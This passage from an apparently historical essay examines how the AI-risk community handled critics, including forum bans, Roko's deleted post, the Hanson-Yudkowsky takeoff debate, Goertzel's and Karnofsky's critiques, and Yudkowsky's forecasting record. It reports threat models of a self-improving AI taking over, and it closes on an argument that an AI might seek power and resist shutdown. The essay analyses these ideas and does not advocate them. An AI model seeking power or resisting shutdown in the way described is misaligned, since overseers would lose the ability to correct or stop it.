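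Muehlhauser gives good evidence against the claim that LessWrong voted down every criticism. That evidence doesn't help much in judging what happened on SL4 six years earlier, when there were no votes and one person could end an argument. Loosemore's comments on LessWrong weren't all unpopular, either. One of his earliest stood at +8, and a member who looked through the others suspected that somebody had gone back and voted them down regardless of their content.

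Yudkowsky's opinion of Loosemore didn't soften. In 2013 he warned another member, in insulting terms, to think carefully before spending time arguing with Loosemore. Readers voted the warning down, and some suggested politer wording. Loosemore wasn't literally silenced, since he went on publishing, wrote a book chapter with Goertzel and argued on Yudkowsky's own site. But he lost access to the one list where the people he most wanted to persuade gathered, and new readers learned of his reputation before they read his arguments.

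### The case for strong moderation

Yudkowsky defended removing people in general terms in his April 2009 essay "Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism", published about six weeks after LessWrong opened to general posting. He argued that good online communities usually die because they won't defend themselves. In his account, a fool joins and makes the conversation slightly less enjoyable. Throwing out one fool seems intolerant, so the members put up with him. The people with the most interesting things to do elsewhere then leave, which makes the community a little worse still and more attractive to other fools.

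The argument depends on losses that nobody sees, because good writers who tire of answering bad comments leave quietly, while a banned critic complains for years. If each long quarrel drives away 5% of a forum's remaining best contributors, the forum will lose about 40% of them after ten quarrels. One LessWrong author with moderation powers later described being in this position, and said they would have posted a piece on the site only if they could have turned off the comments.

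Yudkowsky thought that educated people are especially bad at defending their forums because they have learned to regard censorship as the worst thing an authority can do. He dismissed worries about abusive moderators, writing that they were much rarer than the accusations suggested and that a community that really had them was probably not worth saving. This argument is reasonable when members can easily leave, but it is less convincing for a list like SL4 in 2006, which had few rivals and whose subject, in its owner's opinion, was the survival of humanity.

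The obvious objection to Loosemore's ban is that the moderator was a party to the quarrel. A forum may need a firm moderator, but in that situation it needs a different one, because someone who is sure of being right can easily mistake a critic who won't give in for a fool who can't learn.

An invented example shows what this does to the value of a ban as evidence. Suppose half of all stubborn critics are wasting everybody's time and the other half have a point. A neutral moderator bans 60% of the time-wasters and, by mistake, 5% of the others. When this moderator bans someone, the chance that the person was a time-waster is:

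0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) = 92%

An owner who is judging critics of his own theory also bans 60% of the time-wasters but, because he finds good objections harder to recognise, 30% of the critics who have a point:

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30) = 67%

Members who treat the two bans alike will be too quick to dismiss the people the second moderator wronged. Loosemore says the institute's supporters dismissed him in this way for years.

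Burch's 1998 rules for the Extropians addressed this problem, at least on paper, by allowing an appeal to members who held no office. There is no sign that Loosemore could appeal to anyone on SL4 other than Yudkowsky.

### The deletions of 2010

LessWrong had voting and many more readers, but Yudkowsky could still delete posts. In July 2010 a member called Roko posted an argument that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist and hadn't helped to create it. If that were right, reading the argument would put the reader in danger. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and took the post down. He wrote that he wanted to spare people nightmares and avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to carry out such blackmail, though he doubted that anyone understood the idea well enough to create that motive. Roko left a few days later and deleted his other posts.

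Roko accepted most of the community's assumptions about AI and had drawn an alarming conclusion from them, so this wasn't a case of protecting the founder's ideas from a critic. But Yudkowsky also suppressed discussion of the argument for years, so members who thought it was nonsense couldn't easily explain why on LessWrong, where people were worrying about it. The secrecy helped make the argument one of the best-known things about the site.

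Members disagreed about the deletion. One guessed that about half of the regular readers had seen the post and that the vast majority of those accepted the decision. Another objected that deleting posts over tiny, unmeasurable risks made everyone look paranoid, which would harm the cause more than the post could. A third thought Yudkowsky was brilliant on the theory of rationality but responded poorly to risks in practice because he reacted emotionally.

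The strangest protest was *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*. Its author had promised to raise the risk of human extinction by 0.0001% whenever Yudkowsky censored a post, and now announced having done so. The author called the situation symmetrical because Yudkowsky made laws for the site and the author made laws for Yudkowsky. As the title indicates, readers disapproved. The votes are weak evidence of how readers felt about censorship, since even those who opposed it had good reason to vote down a threat against all of humanity.

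A small incident two years later is better evidence of deference. In the discussion under Karnofsky's critique, Yudkowsky denied, partly in capitals, that he had banned Roko's post. Dai found and quoted a copy of the announcement. Yudkowsky immediately withdrew the claim, said he had little trust in his memory, and thanked Dai. Another member then admitted that they had vividly remembered the announcement but "chickened out" of mentioning it, because the capitals suggested that Yudkowsky knew what he was talking about and wouldn't take correction well.

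Dai was disconcerted that somebody with proof could be so afraid of a rebuke. Yudkowsky replied that, despite plentiful evidence, his mind resisted the idea that he could now hurt people much more than he could at twelve. The mistake was corrected within one thread, but it took a member with Dai's standing to do it. Anybody who watched Loosemore's ban in 2006 had more reason to keep quiet, and the archive would have no record of objections that people chose not to post.

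### The ban on Said Achmiz

By 2025 Oliver Habryka, rather than Yudkowsky, ran LessWrong from day to day. That August, Habryka banned Said Achmiz, one of the site's most persistent commenters, for three years. Achmiz was known for asking authors what they meant and whether they had examples. In a very long post explaining the ban, Habryka said he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year trying to get Achmiz to comment in a way he considered good for the site.

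Habryka's main complaint was that a one-line demand for examples takes a minute to write but may take an author hours to answer, and that an author who doesn't answer looks evasive. The moderators thought Achmiz did too little of the work of understanding other people's posts. They also said anyone who posted on LessWrong ran a real risk of getting a hundred comments about Achmiz's behaviour and whether banning anybody was ever acceptable.

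Achmiz disputed this in detail in the replies. He listed his comments in one of the threads held against him, leaving out those about moderation, and noted that several had high scores. He thought this made it implausible that he had refused to do any work. He also said that the moderators themselves had started nearly all of the hundred-comment threads and kept them going.

One member who defended the moderators said that they had the "mandate of heaven". He or she argued that the site was still impressive, that any replacement would probably be much worse, and that the moderators had not forfeited their right to decide through a pattern of serious rule-breaking. The same member acknowledged that Zack Davis, another long-standing contributor, treated the ban and the reasons for it as evidence against the moderators. It is hard for one commenter to undermine such a mandate, because the defence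 rests on the quality of the whole site rather than on whether this decision was right.

Habryka had argued with Achmiz about moderation for years, so he was no more neutral than Yudkowsky had been. But he gave the ban an end date and posted his reasons where Achmiz could answer them line by line. A long argument followed under the post, and readers could follow the links to Achmiz's comments and judge whether he had been treated fairly. Yudkowsky had closed the discussion of Loosemore soon after banning him, and when members took it up again six years later, they were still trying to establish what had happened.

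## Did critics with their own standing fare better? Hanson, Goertzel and Karnofsky

Robin Hanson had started Overcoming Bias, so Yudkowsky could not have banned him from it. Hanson also taught economics at George Mason University and had a reputation that did not depend on Yudkowsky. On the blog, the two men argued, among other things, about when a person should defer to someone who disagrees.

### Whether honest people can disagree

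In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't agree to disagree. Suppose two such people start from the same prior probabilities, and each knows the other's current estimate of some claim, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Their estimates must then be equal, even if they have seen quite different evidence. Six years later the economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis showed how such people could reach agreement just by announcing their estimates in turn.

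An example like theirs helps explain this. Somebody draws a card at random from nine cards numbered 1 to 9. Ann learns only whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is 9. Each knows how the other's information works, and each wants the probability that the card is a 3 or a 4. The card is a 1.

1. Ann knows that the card is 1, 2 or 3, so she says 1/3.
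2. Ben knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so he says 1/2. Ann can now tell that the number is no higher than 4.
3. Ann says 1/3 again. If the card were a 4, she would have worked that out by now and said 1, so Ben can rule out the 4.
4. Ben is left with 1, 2 and 3, and says 1/3.

Neither has told the other what they saw. Ben changed his estimate because Ann didn't change hers, and he could rely on her to have a good reason.

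Real people don't reason perfectly or share all their priors, but Hanson thought they could still learn from the theorem. If two people are equally well informed and equally sensible, neither has grounds to assume that the other is the one who is mistaken, so both should move towards the other's view. Yudkowsky called this the modesty argument. In a paper with his colleague Tyler Cowen, Hanson suggested that most people who go on disagreeing are deceiving themselves about how much more reasonable they are than everyone else. In a talk that Econlib summarised in August 2007, he said that people who disagree with you are usually more right than you think, so you should work on your own biases before joining any cause.

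Yudkowsky gave his objections in a December 2006 essay on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that accurate maps of a city will all agree with each other, but someone who sits at home with the curtains drawn can also make five maps that agree. Aumann's ideal reasoners try only to be accurate and agree as a result, but it doesn't follow that people who try to agree will end up accurate.

Yudkowsky's other objection concerned a creationist who proposes that they both settle on 50%. Suppose Yudkowsky gives evolution a probability of 99% and the creationist gives it 1%. Since evolution is true, their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.0001 and 0.9801, which average 0.49. If both move to 50%, each scores 0.25. The average improves only because the creationist's score does, while Yudkowsky's becomes 2,500 times worse. He thought agreeing to this might be generous but was not a way to find the truth.

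That is a good answer to a creationist but less useful against an equal, because anyone who is wrong can also claim to be the one who has looked out of the window. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* and argued that whole professions can be wrong when nobody in them gains by being right. A person who always defers to them will never notice. But he still needed a way to tell these cases from the ones where the profession is right and the amateur is overconfident.

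Readers of Overcoming Bias therefore got conflicting advice from its two main writers. Hanson wanted them to give more weight to people who disagreed with them, and Yudkowsky wanted them to trust the arguments they could check, but neither advised deferring to a founder.

### Could one project outrun the world?

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky had the kind of disagreement that Hanson thought sensible people shouldn't have. The main part of the book they made from it, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), has 55 posts. Guests wrote three of them, and the two men each wrote roughly half of the rest.

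They agreed about more than the book's title suggests. Both thought that machines would probably match human intelligence within the century and that the economy would then grow enormously faster. Hanson estimated how much faster by looking at earlier accelerations. By his estimates, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, the farming economy about every 900 years, and the industrial economy about every 15. Farming therefore sped up growth by a factor of roughly 280, and industry by a factor of 60. Another acceleration of that size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. In the debate he guessed a doubling time of a week to a month.

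Hanson accepted that change could be rapid, but he doubted that one project could keep the growth to itself. He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it can emerge and dominate most industries. He then asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of everyone else. Despite this rare head start in tools for improving tools, the team didn't take over anything, and by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community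 of builders and users. He also thought that farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier innovations because information leaked and competitors could copy what worked.

Yudkowsky found the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He thought about history in terms of what was doing the designing. Natural selection designed cats, and scientists have made many discoveries with much the same brains as the first farmers. In both cases, the products accumulated while the designer stayed almost the same. In his view, an AI that could rewrite its own code would be the first designer able to redesign itself completely.

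He compared this to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed *c*, the distance covered after time *t* is a straight line:

x = ct

If the wheelbarrow's speed is instead proportional to how far it has already gone, the distance grows exponentially, from a starting point *x*₀:

x = x₀ × e^(kt)

Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to do either very little or a great deal. A simple sum shows why there might be such a threshold. Suppose that each improvement an AI makes to itself allows it to find *r* more. One initial improvement then leads to a total of:

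1 + r + r² + r³ + …

The total is 2 when *r* is 0.5 and 10 when *r* is 0.9. Once *r* reaches 1, the total grows without limit until the AI meets some other constraint, such as its hardware. Nobody in 2008 could measure *r*. The sum also doesn't settle Hanson's question, because if projects copy one another's improvements, the whole industry may pass the threshold before any single project does.

Hanson then checked Yudkowsky's theory against the past. If changes to the designer matter most, they should line up with the moments when growth sped up, and Hanson didn't think they did. Of five dramatic events in the fossil record, perhaps two were changes of that kind. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote was little help to farmers. Yudkowsky protested that Hanson was overinterpreting him, and admitted that he hadn't thought of farming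 when considering major innovations. Hanson replied that if such changes hadn't caused the earlier accelerations, there was no reason to worry that one would cause the next.

This was a strong reply, though Hanson himself had only three accelerations as evidence. Yudkowsky reasonably complained that to use one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

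Yudkowsky's argument about speed was weaker. He calculated that a 2-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 operations in a row in a week and about 10^19 in a century. That is a narrow range on a scale running from the shortest meaningful time in physics to the age of the universe, so he thought that an AI which took off at all would probably take less than a week or more than a century. But this reasoning treats every power of ten as equally likely, even though people know that building, testing and debugging things often takes months or years. He called his argument a naive version of the story.

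### Whose experts?

Much of the debate was about which theories and models to trust. Hanson said that thousands of specialists had spent decades testing ("vetting") economists' models of growth, and that Yudkowsky had made up his own theory without testing it. He wrote that most readers couldn't judge which model was better tested, but the specialists could. In effect, he was asking most readers to defer to economists.

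Yudkowsky found this hard to accept because the specialists had only studied humans, and he wanted evidence that their models would still work for something else. He suggested asking James Miller, an economist who had written one of the guest posts, which parts the profession had really tested. Hanson doubted that Miller had worked much on growth and suggested a colleague, Garrett Jones, instead. Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson had already discussed the issue with Jones, explaining that he himself avoided citing one AI researcher as support because he had influenced that researcher's opinions. Hanson said he would pass on what Jones thought, and Yudkowsky didn't object.

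Two years earlier Loosemore had also asked for an outside expert, and by his account Yudkowsky banned him soon afterwards. The cases aren't quite alike, because Yudkowsky himself proposed the referee in 2008 and was on good terms with Hanson. Still, he probably wouldn't have told Hanson to go away and read a textbook.

The two men did correct each other on small things. When Yudkowsky complained that Hanson had misused the word "unfriendly", Hanson rewrote the sentence. Yudkowsky then agreed with every item on Hanson's list of factors that let one competitor pull ahead, and suggested more, many of which Hanson added. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions from December 2008, Yudkowsky allowed that a takeoff might last two years but said his core argument would still hold. Hanson pointed out in the comments that the rest of the world might then have a year to notice the AI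 and destroy it. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky changed his mind on the main question. Yudkowsky had noticed early on that they saw the problem so differently that each found it easier to believe the other was plainly wrong than to trust the other's rationality. By December he reported that both of them felt "burned", and he doubted that they would ever finish. Hanson's theory of disagreement implied that at least one of them was fooling himself, but he doesn't seem to have taken this as a reason to move towards Yudkowsky's view.

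### What readers concluded

Nobody polled the blog's readers before and after the debate. The closest evidence is a vote at a live rematch in June 2011, held privately at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Hanson reported in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. He rightly put his "win" in quotation marks, since both men lost votes. Yudkowsky lost thirteen and Hanson seven as the total fell from 85 to 65, so quite a few people may have left less sure than they arrived. Hanson added that contrarians usually win such debates.

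By then Hanson and Yudkowsky had narrowed the question to how much a single insight into the design of minds could achieve. Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees have brains not so different from ours, yet humans dominate the planet. Hanson answered that humans came to dominate by accumulating culture, which is of little use below some threshold and enormously useful above it, so no great improvement in design was needed. He also thought most successes in AI came when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods on a larger scale.

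Published reactions to the book didn't follow Yudkowsky either. A blogger at Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson about how fast AI would advance, and was surprised only that Hanson took superintelligence seriously. Haggstrom (2013), a Swedish mathematician, thought both men were humble about what they knew and open to being wrong. Comments on LessWrong were divided. One listener who already leaned towards Hanson found him far more effective in the live debate, while another reader thought Hanson's supporting arguments in 2008 had destroyed his own case.

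Ten years after the book came out, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) scored both men's incidental predictions and put Hanson slightly ahead. It also found that people's memories of the debate differed from the text. In a later discussion, Yudkowsky had said that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, supported a point he had made to Hanson: people have no special part of the brain for designing cars, so one general design can handle many subjects. The scorer searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument. Yudkowsky may have made it somewhere else, but anyone who took his word for who had won would have been relying on a memory that the book didn't support. A later reviewer thought the scorer had misread some of the evidence, and another remarked that if people still dispute whether a prediction came true, it may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting.

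Yudkowsky's institute published a book that included Hanson's side of the argument at full length, which counts strongly against the idea that it hid criticism. The book also ends with a technical report of about 150 pages by Yudkowsky, the institute's founder.

### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel had disagreed with Yudkowsky on SL4 for years and had closer ties to the Singularity Institute than any other critic. In 2008 the institute and Goertzel's company provided the first funding for OpenCog, his open-source project to build a general AI. While the money lasted, he had the title of Director of Research, although he says he directed only his own research there. After a change of leadership, the institute lost interest in OpenCog and he gave up the title, but he stayed on as an adviser.

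In October 2010 Goertzel wrote a blog post about his project, and people influenced by the institute filled the comments. Several hoped he would fail, so that he wouldn't kill everybody. One told him that going ahead without being 100% sure the AI was safe was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel noted that this person probably had no direct connection with the institute, but he received a number of similar comments, and more by email.

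Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, gave his answer at the end of the month. The idea was that anyone who builds an advanced AI without a design that is provably safe will very probably bring about the end of the human race. Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had never found a clear argument for this, which he thought odd in a community so devoted to rationality. He asked readers to send him a link if he had missed one. In the meantime he put the argument together himself from what he had heard people say:

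1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to care about humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon drift into having no respect for them.
3. Once AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from anything except a provably Friendly design will very probably produce an AI that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

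Goertzel thought the first of these was plausible and doubted the rest. He considered human values fairly robust because they had changed many times and survived. He expected AI to approach human level gradually, and he had no strong opinion about how a hard takeoff would turn out if it started from an AI that seemed friendly but had not been proven so.

The word "very" is justified only if both of the last two premises, that there is a hard takeoff and that it then goes badly, are highly probable. If each has a probability of 80%, disaster has a probability of 64%. For disaster to be 90% likely, each needs a probability of about 95%. Yudkowsky had a partial answer from the debate with Hanson, where he argued that several independent considerations each pointed to a hard takeoff, so any one of them might be enough. A 64% chance of extinction would still be enough to justify most of what the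 institute was doing, but it wouldn't show that Goertzel was planning a holocaust.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove a real AI safe. A proof would depend on current physics, which might change, and on a precise definition of safety, which nobody had. He wanted to build simple AIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study how they behaved. Humanity could then use what it had learned to decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. But his plan assumed that the early systems would be weak enough to study safely, which people who expected a hard takeoff denied.

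Goertzel wrote that other well-informed futurists who knew the institute's views also rejected the Scary Idea, and he named Hanson, Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil. He was partly right about Hanson, who replied in *Goertzel on Friendly AI* (2010) that he was sceptical that an unnoticed machine in a basement would take over the world within a month. But Hanson also thought growth would probably speed up suddenly and lead to creatures whose values people would dislike. He saw little point in trying to coordinate against this any time soon. LessWrong readers noticed that Goertzel had less reason to include Bostrom, who had written at length about the dangers of superintelligence.

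Goertzel's claim that he couldn't find the argument puzzled some of those readers, because his summary matched what they had been reading for years. Others saw that this supported him. Somebody could post a link to a clear statement if one existed, and otherwise the institute should write one. A defender could point to the chapter that had annoyed Hibbard, which Yudkowsky wrote for Bostrom's book. But many people who asked for the argument were sent to the Sequences, which are more than a million words long.

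Fifteen months later the institute's new director, Luke Muehlhauser, invited Goertzel to a public exchange. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) began with points they agreed on, such as that involuntary death is bad and that humanity is on a risky course.

### Karnofsky's critique

Holden Karnofsky had no standing in AI. He had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, and donors kept asking him about the Singularity Institute. In June 2010 he wrote on the GiveWell (2010) blog that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He didn't think the institute was a good place to give money, but said he was open to changing his mind in either direction. He interviewed its staff in early 2011, and in May 2012 he set out his objections in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

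Karnofsky's opening objection was that even a "Friendly" AI would be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute switched one on, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a formal argument that its design was safe. He argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and that this one would risk the world on an untested theory. He borrowed part of the case from a LessWrong comment by Wei Dai, who had pointed out that cryptographers regularly prove a system secure and then discover that the proof, or their definition of "secure", was wrong.

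The objection that got the most attention was about tools. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to drive there. Karnofsky thought an advanced AI could work the same way:

- A tool calculates which action would best achieve some goal, then explains the answer to a person.
- An agent calculates which action would best achieve the goal, then does it.

Karnofsky wrote that nearly all software was a tool rather than an agent, and he asked why anyone should assume advanced AI would be different. He argued that a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone and could help people design safe agents later. He complained that the institute had hardly discussed the possibility. The closest he could find was an old post in which Yudkowsky said that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this too vague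 to count as a reply.

He also considered the institute's scenario too specific. He thought specialised AIs might change the world so much before general AI arrived that any theory of Friendliness written beforehand would be useless. He compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He had read the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate and didn't think it had much bearing on his objections.

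The rest of the post was about the organisation. Karnofsky thought it had few impressive endorsements and published little. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to back this up. He suspected the belief led them to blame other people's reasoning when their arguments failed to persuade. A theft of $118,803, 22% of the institute's 2009 budget, also bothered him. He concluded that donors would probably help the institute's mission more by withholding their money.

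Karnofsky specified what would change his mind. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of reply that the director or a majority of the board had approved.

### The institute's answer

Muehlhauser saw a draft before publication, and Karnofsky printed his comment at the top. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". He put the argument about tools in the second group. Goertzel had made much the same complaint about the lack of clear writing eighteen months earlier.

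LessWrong's readers voted Karnofsky's post to the top of the site, as Muehlhauser later reminded Loosemore. One reader called it excellent and opened a separate thread for each objection so none would get lost. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* (2012), a commenter answered that trying to build a Friendly AI might well fail, but that not trying would almost certainly produce an unfriendly one. Others sided with Karnofsky and even went further. One had thought for years that nobody could prove an AI Friendly, and now suspected that a bungled attempt might be worse than none. Another commenter asked who had ever said that the institute wouldn't test its designs.

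Muehlhauser listed what the institute had changed since September 2011. It now had a database of donors, a strategic plan, monthly progress reports and a list of research problems it was working on. Three or four people regularly checked its bank accounts. It had hired a philosopher to explain Yudkowsky's decision theory in a form an academic journal might publish. People who wanted the basics in plain language could now read a short series of essays instead of the Sequences.

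All this came before Karnofsky's post, so the post can't have caused it. His interview of early 2011 came before the changes and raised some of the same points, so it may have helped. The more obvious cause is Muehlhauser, who arrived as an intern that April and became director in November. When he telephoned the institute's advisers, most of them said nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

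Muehlhauser, the institute's director, and Yudkowsky, its founder, then argued publicly in the comments. Yudkowsky wrote that the improvements couldn't have happened without more money than the institute had in earlier years. Muehlhauser replied that most of them had cost very little and came straight out of a beginner's guide to running a nonprofit. He said the obstacle had been "a gap in general rationality", a remarkable statement from the director of an institute that promoted rationality. Yudkowsky explained that he had known he couldn't run the institute and had relied on other people, who hadn't managed it either. He said the money had kept it going until it could hire Muehlhauser. When somebody asked whether Muehlhauser was allowed to say such things on the public internet, he answered that the board had met since and hadn't even questioned him about it.

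Yudkowsky gave the official reply on tools that June, and Muehlhauser gave the one on the organisation in July. Yudkowsky didn't accept that tools were the natural default. He argued that Karnofsky's suggestion was one of a great many that people might make, and that the institute could hardly have answered each one in advance.

### Karnofsky changes his mind

In September 2016 Karnofsky published "Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About", one of which was the danger of advanced AI. He had once guessed that AI experts had good reasons for not worrying but hadn't bothered to explain them, and he had thought the difference between tools and agents was likely one of those reasons. He came to think the experts had no such reasons after getting to know people in machine learning, watching how they received Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and hearing reports of a safety conference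 in Puerto Rico.

Karnofsky had resisted Yudkowsky's arguments for years, and he changed his mind largely because he found that other experts couldn't refute them, so it is hard to call this deference to Yudkowsky. In a sense he followed Hanson's advice, giving weight to the people who seemed to disagree with Yudkowsky until he found that they hadn't thought much about the question.

Karnofsky didn't come round to the institute's plan either. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which he by then helped lead, gave MIRI $500,000 while stating strong reservations about its research. Larger grants followed, but a donor can think a danger is real and still doubt that the people who first pointed it out are the right ones to deal with it.

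### Standing, arguments or money

Loosemore's suspicion that the institute was interested in Karnofsky's donors is reasonable. Karnofsky had written that, if persuaded, he would probably try to raise money for the institute, and few organisations would ignore that. Goertzel, by contrast, had once received money from the institute and had none to offer it.

But Muehlhauser opened his dialogue with Goertzel in January 2012, four months before Karnofsky's post, when he had nothing to gain from it financially. The change of director explains both exchanges better than money does, and it makes comparing Goertzel's reception in 2010 with Karnofsky's in 2012 risky, even though they made nearly the same complaint. Most of the hostile comments in 2010 and most of the votes for Karnofsky came from supporters, who had no budget to protect. They may have reacted differently because Goertzel was building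 the thing they feared, while Karnofsky only wanted them to stop giving money to the Singularity Institute.

The quality of the arguments mattered too. Karnofsky's post was long, careful and polite, and he told the institute how to answer him. Hibbard had been nearly as careful in 2003, with a better proposal for inspecting computers than anything the institute then had, but Yudkowsky gave him only a few hours of attention at a time. A well-made argument could still be wrong, though. The institute published a full official reply to Karnofsky's argument about tools, and he later gave up the conclusion he had drawn from it.

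These critics seem to have received time and courtesy because of their standing. Hanson got weeks of detailed replies, an agreed referee and a book. None of the three persuaded Yudkowsky to give up hard takeoff or Friendly AI. The institute conceded points about its bookkeeping, its website and its lack of a plain introduction, all of which an outsider could check in an afternoon.

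## Was the founder's judgement reliable enough to defer to?

Hanson, Goertzel and Karnofsky failed to change Yudkowsky's main beliefs. How much that mattered depends on how good his judgement was. If he forecast much better than everyone else, people who trusted him may have done well, even without understanding his arguments.

Ben Garfinkel addressed this question in June 2022 in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. A few years earlier, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing list discussions to learn how the field began. He came away thinking that Yudkowsky had built his work at each stage of his career around a dramatic and confident belief about technology, and that these beliefs had turned out wrong or at least looked overconfident. Yet Garfinkel kept meeting people who thought Yudkowsky's record was exceptional.

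Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few per cent, which he called extremely high. But he objected to people giving Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom extra weight because it came from him.

### Nanotechnology by 2010

In an essay he last revised around 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought it could destroy the planet and that people were virtually certain to misuse it, so he wanted superintelligence to come first. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of the case for founding the Singularity Institute. Nobody has built such technology yet.

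Oliver Habryka thought this was like criticising someone's school essays. Yudkowsky wrote most of the piece at seventeen, and he disowns his early work on his website. Habryka listed some of his own teenage beliefs, such as that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within a year. Garfinkel replied that very few young people decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then start an organisation to deal with it. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, thought Yudkowsky deserved credit for acting on his beliefs. He also pointed out that Drexler, the leading authority on nanotechnology, had been nearly as wrong about the date.

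Garfinkel makes the stronger argument. Acting on a belief may be admirable, but it also shows how firmly the person held it. The forecast also closely resembles the one Yudkowsky now makes about AI.

One reader offered a stranger defence. If Yudkowsky had been right, everyone would be dead and nobody could give him credit, so perhaps survival shouldn't count against him. Another reader answered with a story about two captives in a room with a mysterious device. One of them, Eli, says that it is a bomb with a 50% chance of exploding every minute. Suppose the other captive starts out 99% sure that Eli is right. If he is, they have 1 chance in 1,024 of surviving ten minutes. If he is wrong, they are safe. After ten quiet minutes, the chance that Eli is right is:

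0.99 × (1/1,024) / (0.99 × (1/1,024) + 0.01) ≈ 9%

Survival is therefore evidence against a prophet of doom, as long as the prophet gave a date. The first reader conceded the point.

### A small team builds the AI

In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his institute's AI to become more than human between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". That year the institute was promoting Flare, a programming language that it expected to solve problems no other language realistically could. By 2005 Yudkowsky had a newer theory of AI, which he thought might let a very small team of brilliant people build the AI. The institute never built it, and Garfinkel knew of no promising later work based on these ideas.

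Habryka noted that Yudkowsky had called the 2001 dates only a guess. Gwern Branwen, an essayist who had followed Yudkowsky on SL4 since about 2003, remembered thinking that Flare was ludicrous and said almost no work went into it. Bensinger didn't blame Yudkowsky for trying, but thought it "very dumb" to believe that the institute's first, untested idea would produce a general AI.

Yudkowsky corrected part of this himself. By about 2006 he had written on his website that he no longer considered the theory in his main paper of the period useful for building AI. But the forecast matters more to the question of deference than the one about nanotechnology, because the institute was asking people to fund this team.

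### The brain in the basement

Garfinkel took his next example from the book of Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky described a team of programmers who find some deep new insights and build an AI in their basement that is clever enough to reprogram itself. Hanson asked whether he expected growth of twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky said that this sounded wrong except perhaps at the end, once the AI had nanotechnology. He expected it to take some years to reach a critical point, after which the AI would improve by a factor of between 100 and 1,000,000 before it had nanotechnology.

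Garfinkel thought such an extreme forecast needed much stronger support than Yudkowsky gave. One of Yudkowsky's reasons was that the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, so the design of a mind can't be very long. Garfinkel answered that a short program may still need an enormous computer. He thought progress since the debate fitted Hanson's side better, because it had depended on huge amounts of computing power and data.

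Branwen disagreed, pointing out that a few dozen lines of very general code had taken over whole fields of AI, whereas Hanson had expected many specialised systems. Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project to type common sense into a computer by hand, which Garfinkel agreed looked like a dead end. Habryka cited Paul Christiano as saying that Hanson came out of the debate badly. Christiano replied in the thread that he had meant Hanson's dates for AI. He thought Hanson had done better on whether progress would be gradual and whether one project would pull far ahead. Habryka then edited his comment.

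Garfinkel also complained that Yudkowsky had treated his early arguments for AI risk as almost decisive, although they usually started from a sudden takeoff. Habryka replied that the arguments work about as well if the takeoff lasts a year as if it lasts a week. He is probably right about the danger, but a year leaves much more time to respond.

### Coherence arguments

The last disputed example is an argument and not a forecast. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps they have the drink they started with and are three pence poorer. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern says that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions of consistency chooses as if to maximise expected utility:

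expected utility = sum of (probability of each outcome × its utility)

Yudkowsky made an argument of this kind central to a 2016 introduction to AI risk. Listeners could easily take it to mean that a sufficiently intelligent AI must pursue some goal single-mindedly, and would therefore try to gain power and stop people from switching it off.

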